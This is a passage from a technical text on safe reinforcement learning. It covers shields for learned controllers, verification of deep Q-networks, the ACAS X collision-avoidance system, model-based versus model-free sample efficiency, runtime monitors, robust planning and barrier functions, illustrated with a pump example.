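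T remains valid when the goal changes. If the reward for a fast step fell from 2 to 1.05, the same transition probabilities would give a value of 9.63 for always fast and 10 for always slow. The operator could switch to slow without collecting new data from the pump.

Action values alone do not determine the probability of failure. For example, running fast has a value of 18.35 both for the original pump and for a pump that cannot break and earns 1.835 per fast step, but the second pump's probability of failing within ten steps is 0.

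### A shield for a learned driver

Bouton and colleagues used a transition function to build a shield for a simulated car that has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. A deep Q-network chooses between hard braking, moderate braking, constant speed and acceleration. The shield limits its choices as follows:

1. Engineers write down how another car and a pedestrian move, including random variation, and divide positions and speeds into a grid.
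2. They state the requirement in temporal logic: no collision until the car has completed the turn, with a probability above 0.9999.
3. A model checker calculates P(s,a), the highest achievable probability of meeting the requirement after action a in state s. P is 1 at the goal and 0 after a collision. Everywhere else, value iteration solves

$$P(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} P(s',a')$$

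4. During training and afterwards, the network chooses only among actions with P above 0.9999.
5. If no action qualifies, the car takes the one with the highest P.

For the scenario with both a car and a pedestrian, the shield combined two simpler ones and allowed only actions that passed both. If no action passed both, the car braked hard. The table shows the collision rate and average number of steps per crossing in 10,000 simulations.

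| Other traffic | Hand-written rules | DQN with a collision penalty | DQN with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.05%, 42 steps | 0.63%, 23 steps | 0%, 17 steps |
| Car | 2.18%, 27 steps | 0.20%, 15 steps | 0%, 22 steps |
| Both | 3.62%, 42 steps | 0.96%, 22 steps | 0%, 28 steps |

A policy that chose at random among the permitted actions also had no collisions, but took 76 to 87 steps. The shield therefore prevented the collisions, and learning reduced the number of steps. Without the shield, raising the collision penalty to 5 made the car stay where it was.

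Bouton and colleagues state that the trained policy inherits the guarantee, but this does not hold for every system. P is calculated on the assumption that the car acts as safely as possible after the current action, but the learned policy may take another small risk at the next step. In the pump example, the pump has a 0.99 chance of never breaking if one fast step is followed only by slow ones. A shield with a threshold of 0.98 would therefore allow a fast step every time, and a policy that always took one would be certain to break the pump eventually.

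In general, each permitted step can raise the failure probability by as much as one minus the threshold, which allows a total of up to 0.28% over 28 steps with a threshold of 0.9999. Ten thousand runs without a collision put the collision rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, which is encouraging but does not confirm the intended 0.01%.

T also allows a stricter design that tracks accumulated risk. With a limit of 5% over ten steps, for example, the operator could run the pump fast five times, for a total risk of 4.9%, and would then have to run it slow.

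### Choosing a replacement action

A shield that blocks an action must replace it, often with the closest safe action. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that this can be a poor choice even when the action values are correct. Suppose a learner controlling a pump selects speed 10, but only speeds up to 7 are safe. Speed 7 is the closest safe speed, but if it makes the pump vibrate, speed 3 may have a higher value. Gros et al. recommend taking the safe action with the highest estimated value.

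The learning target must also use only actions that the shield allows. Otherwise, the initial value of an action that the shield always blocks can inflate the other estimates, as happened with the slow-only pump log.

Adding a shield after training causes a further problem, because the learned values assume that the system can carry out every action. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this by planning a few steps ahead. Dyna-Q is a version of Q-learning that also learns a model and trains on simulated steps from it. At each real step, their method does the following:

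1. It checks whether the learner's preferred actions would stay safe for the next N steps. If so, the system takes the first of them.
2. If not, it copies the action values of all states within N+1 steps.
3. It updates the copy with simulated steps in which the shield replaces every unsafe action.
4. It picks an action from the updated copy, usually the best one and occasionally a random one. The shield checks this action too before the system carries it out.

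The system never violates its constraints if it starts in a state where a fallback controller can keep it safe, and if the safety model includes every transition that can occur. Engineers have to supply the fallback controller.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on small grids that changed after training. When new obstacles blocked the learned route, plain Dyna-Q hit one, and a simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with stopping left the agent stuck forever. The predictive shield also got stuck with N = 0, but with N = 1 it reached the goal without retraining, in 6% more steps than the shortest route.

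In another grid, a gate stayed closed until the third step. The simple shield happened to do best, because it waited at the gate. The predictive shield with N = 1 took about 6% more steps than the optimum, and a retrained Dyna-Q agent took 35% more.

Moving obstacles are harder because a guarantee has to cover every place they could be. An obstacle that moves one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid.

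### Checking a network before deployment

T can also help engineers check a trained network before it controls anything. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate upper limits on the failure probability of deep Q-networks that balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart. They assume an exact formula for the motion and a known fault, in which each action runs twice with probability 0.2.

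There are infinitely many starting states, so the method works with boxes, such as all angles between 1 and 2 degrees combined with a range of speeds:

1. For each box, calculate limits on the network's outputs. If they do not settle which action the network picks, split the box and try again.
2. Use the formula for the motion to find boxes that contain every possible next state, with and without the fault.
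3. Repeat for the required number of steps, and calculate the highest failure probability that any path through the boxes allows.

The result can be too high but not too low, because the boxes contain every state the system could reach and some it could not. Splitting the starting boxes with the highest limits makes the result more precise.

For some starting regions of the pendulum, the method proved that failure was impossible within seven steps. This took about 50 minutes and a model with up to 225,000 states, for a network with three layers of 64 units. Seven steps is only 0.14 seconds in the standard version of the cart task, and Bacci and Parker trained their networks on episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

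### Collision avoidance from a stated model

Aircraft collision avoidance shows what engineers can do with a good model of a limited problem. TCAS, the system on large airliners, predicts flight paths with a deterministic model and hand-written rules. In 2002, it issued a climb instruction to one of two aircraft over Überlingen in Germany, but the pilot followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a successor, ACAS X, whose model allows for pilots responding late or not at all.

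The designers computed ACAS X's advice by dynamic programming. They gave near-collisions a large penalty and alerts a small one, then worked backwards in time from the moment of a possible collision. The model has up to 10 million states, but the calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produces a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second and looks up the best advice in the table.

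The designers worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had also used large amounts of radar data to build statistical models of how aircraft encounter each other. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (2008) describes these models. Few other safety-critical systems have such extensive records of ordinary operation.

Because ACAS X has an explicit model, outsiders could check it. von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, rebuilt an early version from published descriptions. Their model covers two aircraft in the last 40 seconds before they would meet. After a new instruction to climb or descend, the pilot has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow it, so the average delay is about six seconds.

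From the worst starting state, the probability of passing within 100 feet was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. If the pilot always reacted at once, it was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸. In some situations, the system gave no advice although a near-collision was imminent. The probability of reaching one of these was at most 0.3% from any starting state. A finer grid generally lowered the estimated collision risk, which suggests, but does not prove, that the coarse grid overestimated it.

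These figures describe the model and can depend heavily on its assumptions. The first two differ by a factor of 30,000 only because they assume different pilot reaction speeds.

### The parachute switch

Lazarus and colleagues could not use dynamic programming to train their parachute switch. Their simulator used more than 250 variables, and a grid with only ten values for each would have more than 10^250 states. The autopilot was also a black box, so they used Q-learning instead.

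The switch does not use a deep network, because it was designed so that others could verify it. The value of each action is a weighted sum of a few features: the distances to the edges of the permitted airspace, the drone's speed in each direction, the wind, and whether the parachute is already open. An engineer can read the weights directly and check, for example, that moving quickly towards a nearby edge raises the value of opening the parachute.

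Leaving the permitted airspace has a reward of −1, and opening the parachute has a reward of −α. Ignoring discounting, α = 0.1 makes opening the parachute worthwhile when the chance of leaving the airspace is above roughly 10%. When training started from random weights, the switch learned to open the parachute in every episode, so it was first trained on data from a simple rule that opens the parachute within a fixed distance of an edge.

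In simulations with random wind, a drone without a switch left the airspace about a quarter of the time. The learned switch consistently gave a better trade-off between staying inside and opening the parachute than the simple rule. Lazarus and colleagues report this trade-off as curves and leave a safety analysis of the complete system, with its non-linear motion, to future work. A readable switch is easier to check, but its weights are not enough to calculate a failure probability without a model of the drone and the wind.

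### When a model takes less data to learn

If the transition function is unknown, a learner can estimate it and plan with the estimate. In the tabular case, the worst-case number of samples required then scales with the third power of the effective horizon, rather than the fourth power as in Q-learning. With function approximation, this approach can require exponentially fewer samples.

In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) prove that, for a family of decision processes with H steps, a model-based learner can need far fewer runs than a model-free one. If the model-based learner has a list of candidate models that includes the true one, the number of runs it needs grows only polynomially with H. The model-free learner has the optimal value functions and policies of the same candidates, but can use a state only through the outputs of those functions.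 If it has far fewer than 2^H runs (about 10¹⁵ for H = 50), then on some process in the family it has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing a policy that falls short of the optimum by more than half the largest possible total reward.

A model can be much more compact than a list of states. Suppose a state has 50 parts with four possible values each, and the next value of each part depends only on one part and the action. With two actions and 50 time steps, 80,000 numbers describe all the transitions among the roughly 10³⁰ states. A model-free learner may be unable to detect this structure from the outputs of its candidate value functions.

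Two caveats make the comparison less one-sided. Sun and colleagues point out that assuming the candidate models include the true model is stronger than assuming the candidate value functions include Q*. A richer class of value functions can also reveal the hidden information and remove the gap.

A related result in control theory concerns the linear-quadratic problem, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control inputs, plus noise, and costs are quadratic. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht as evidence that the number of samples needed grows more slowly with the number of variables for model-based methods than for model-free ones.

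For intuition, suppose there are 20 state variables and 5 inputs. The linear model then has 500 unknown coefficients, but each transition gives 20 equations, so 25 varied transitions are enough if there is no noise. The quadratic action-value function of a fixed policy has 325 coefficients, and each transition gives only one equation.

### When a model is simpler than Q*

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which T is simple but Q* is not. The state is a row of n lights, each action flips two of them, and the agent is rewarded when all are off. It can reach the reward only if the number of lit lights is even. Computing Q* therefore requires determining whether that number is even, and a logic circuit with a fixed number of layers needs exponentially many components to do this.

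A circuit with more layers can do it easily, so this gap is partly about depth. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) therefore constructs problems with a larger gap. Their transition function is still easy to represent, but calculating the optimal policy or its value is NP-complete, so no efficient method for it is known. In another family of problems, the model and the optimal policy are both simple and only the value function is hard.

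Zhu and colleagues also trained networks on simulated robot tasks and found consistently lower errors for the transitions and rewards than for Q*. This supports learning a model in such tasks, but planning can still be hard even when the model is simple. In Feng and Zhong's example, a learner that knows T exactly still has to solve an NP-complete problem to act optimally.

A transition function can be harder to learn than the value of an action. A model of a street camera's images has to predict moving leaves and shadows, while the value of braking may depend only on the distance to the car ahead.

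### A learned model has the same gaps as its data

Calculations that use T are only as accurate as T itself. Suppose engineers estimate the pump's transition function from a log of 100 fast steps. At the true failure rate, such a log contains no breakages 37% of the time and three breakages 6% of the time.

| Calculated from | True T | Log with no breakage | Log with three breakages |
|---|---|---|---|
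| Failure probability per fast step | 1% | 0 | 3% |
| Failure probability over ten fast steps | 9.6% | 0 | 26% |
| Value of always fast | 18.35 | 20 | 15.75 |
| Speeds that a zero-risk shield allows | Slow | Both | Slow |

A shield built from the log with no breakage would let the learner run fast forever. With one breakage in the log, the estimated breakage probability is 1%, which is correct, but the 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. The probability of failure within ten steps could then be anywhere from 0.25% to 43%.

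Developers can at least calculate how accurate a model must be. If each prediction assigns at most ε of its probability to the wrong outcomes, the model's estimate of the probability of failure over k steps is off by at most kε. To keep that error within one percentage point over 1,000 steps, this bound requires ε to be at most 0.00001. Estimating the probability of a rare failure that accurately by counting alone takes hundreds of thousands of trials, much like testing the policy directly.

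Planning can make errors worse through the same selection effect that inflates the maximum in Q-learning. In the earlier example of a pump with twenty equally risky speeds, a planner would choose a speed with no recorded breakage and predict that the pump never breaks.

An error that makes an action look useless can last longer than one that makes it look useful, because the planner avoids the action and collects no data that could correct the mistake. Jin and colleagues note that Dyna-Q adapts poorly when a blocked move becomes possible, as when the gate in their grid opened.

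### Watching for a mismatch

Formal proofs depend on the model in the same way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer address this with a monitor that compares each observed transition with the model used in the proof. While the transitions match the model, the learner may choose only actions that the proof covers. If a transition doesn't match, the proof no longer applies, so the learner may try any action and learns to steer the system back to conditions that the model describes. Fulton and Platzer prove that the learner stays safe as long as the real system matches the model.

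The monitor works best for models that rule out some transitions entirely. If a model assigns zero probability to a breakage at the slow speed, a single breakage at that speed refutes it. But if it assigns fast steps a breakage probability of 0.001 and the real one is 0.01, one breakage does not contradict the model. The monitor also detects a mismatch only after it has happened, which is too late if the unexpected transition is the accident.

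### Planning for a range of transition functions

Robust methods replace the single estimate of T with an uncertainty set, a collection of transition functions that might be correct, and plan for the worst one:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\tilde T \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

A common choice for U(s,a) is the set of all distributions obtained by moving at most σ of the estimate's probability between next states. For the pump, the worst case moves σ from "running" to "broken".

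More caution about every action does not always lead to a safer choice, because the choice also depends on the shape of this set. With σ = 0.2 for both speeds, the worst-case failure probability is 0.21 for fast and 0.2 for slow, even though slow never actually breaks the pump. The robust values are then 6.92 for fast and 5.98 for slow, so the cautious method picks the dangerous speed. If engineers know that slow is safe and apply the uncertainty only to fast, the values are 9.11 for fast and 10 for slow, so it picks slow.

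Many robust methods estimate and store the transition function T. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025, revised October 2026) presents an algorithm that learns from a single trajectory without doing this. The algorithm replaces some high-value next states with a fixed one, so that the update reflects the worst case. The main term of its sample bound is no larger than that of ordinary Q-learning, and is a tenth as large when γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1.

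Someone still has to choose σ. After 100 fast steps without a breakage, failure probabilities up to about 0.03 can't be ruled out with 95% confidence, so σ has to be about 0.03 to cover them. The trajectory doesn't contain the data needed to tell whether this value is enough once conditions change.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

Barrier functions limit how quickly a system may approach danger. Suppose a cart's barrier function is its distance from a wall, and each step must leave at least 80% of the current distance. From 10 metres the cart may move to 8, then to 6.4, so it never reaches the wall. A filter uses a model of the cart's motion to check each action and changes any that would break the rule.

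If the model is learned from data, the filter needs a margin for prediction error. Suppose the model's predictions can be wrong by up to half a metre. From 10 metres, the predicted distance must then be at least 8.5 metres. From 2 metres, it must be at least 2.1 metres, so the cart has to back away. If the cart cannot reverse, no action satisfies the rule.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists this lack of a permitted action among the main open problems for strict filters, along with systems that get stuck. Many newer methods add a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that must keep falling so that the system settles at its goal. The filter's safety condition and the Lyapunov condition then have to hold at once, which is harder when the model is uncertain. According to the review, research has moved towards model-free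 versions since 2017. Systems with many variables or incomplete observations remain the main obstacle for all these methods, the review adds.

An engineer could give the cart more freedom by assuming a smaller prediction error. With a margin of 0.1 metres, the cart could get to half a metre from the wall before having to back away. But if the real error can reach half a metre, the cart can hit the wall even though the filter classifies every step as safe.
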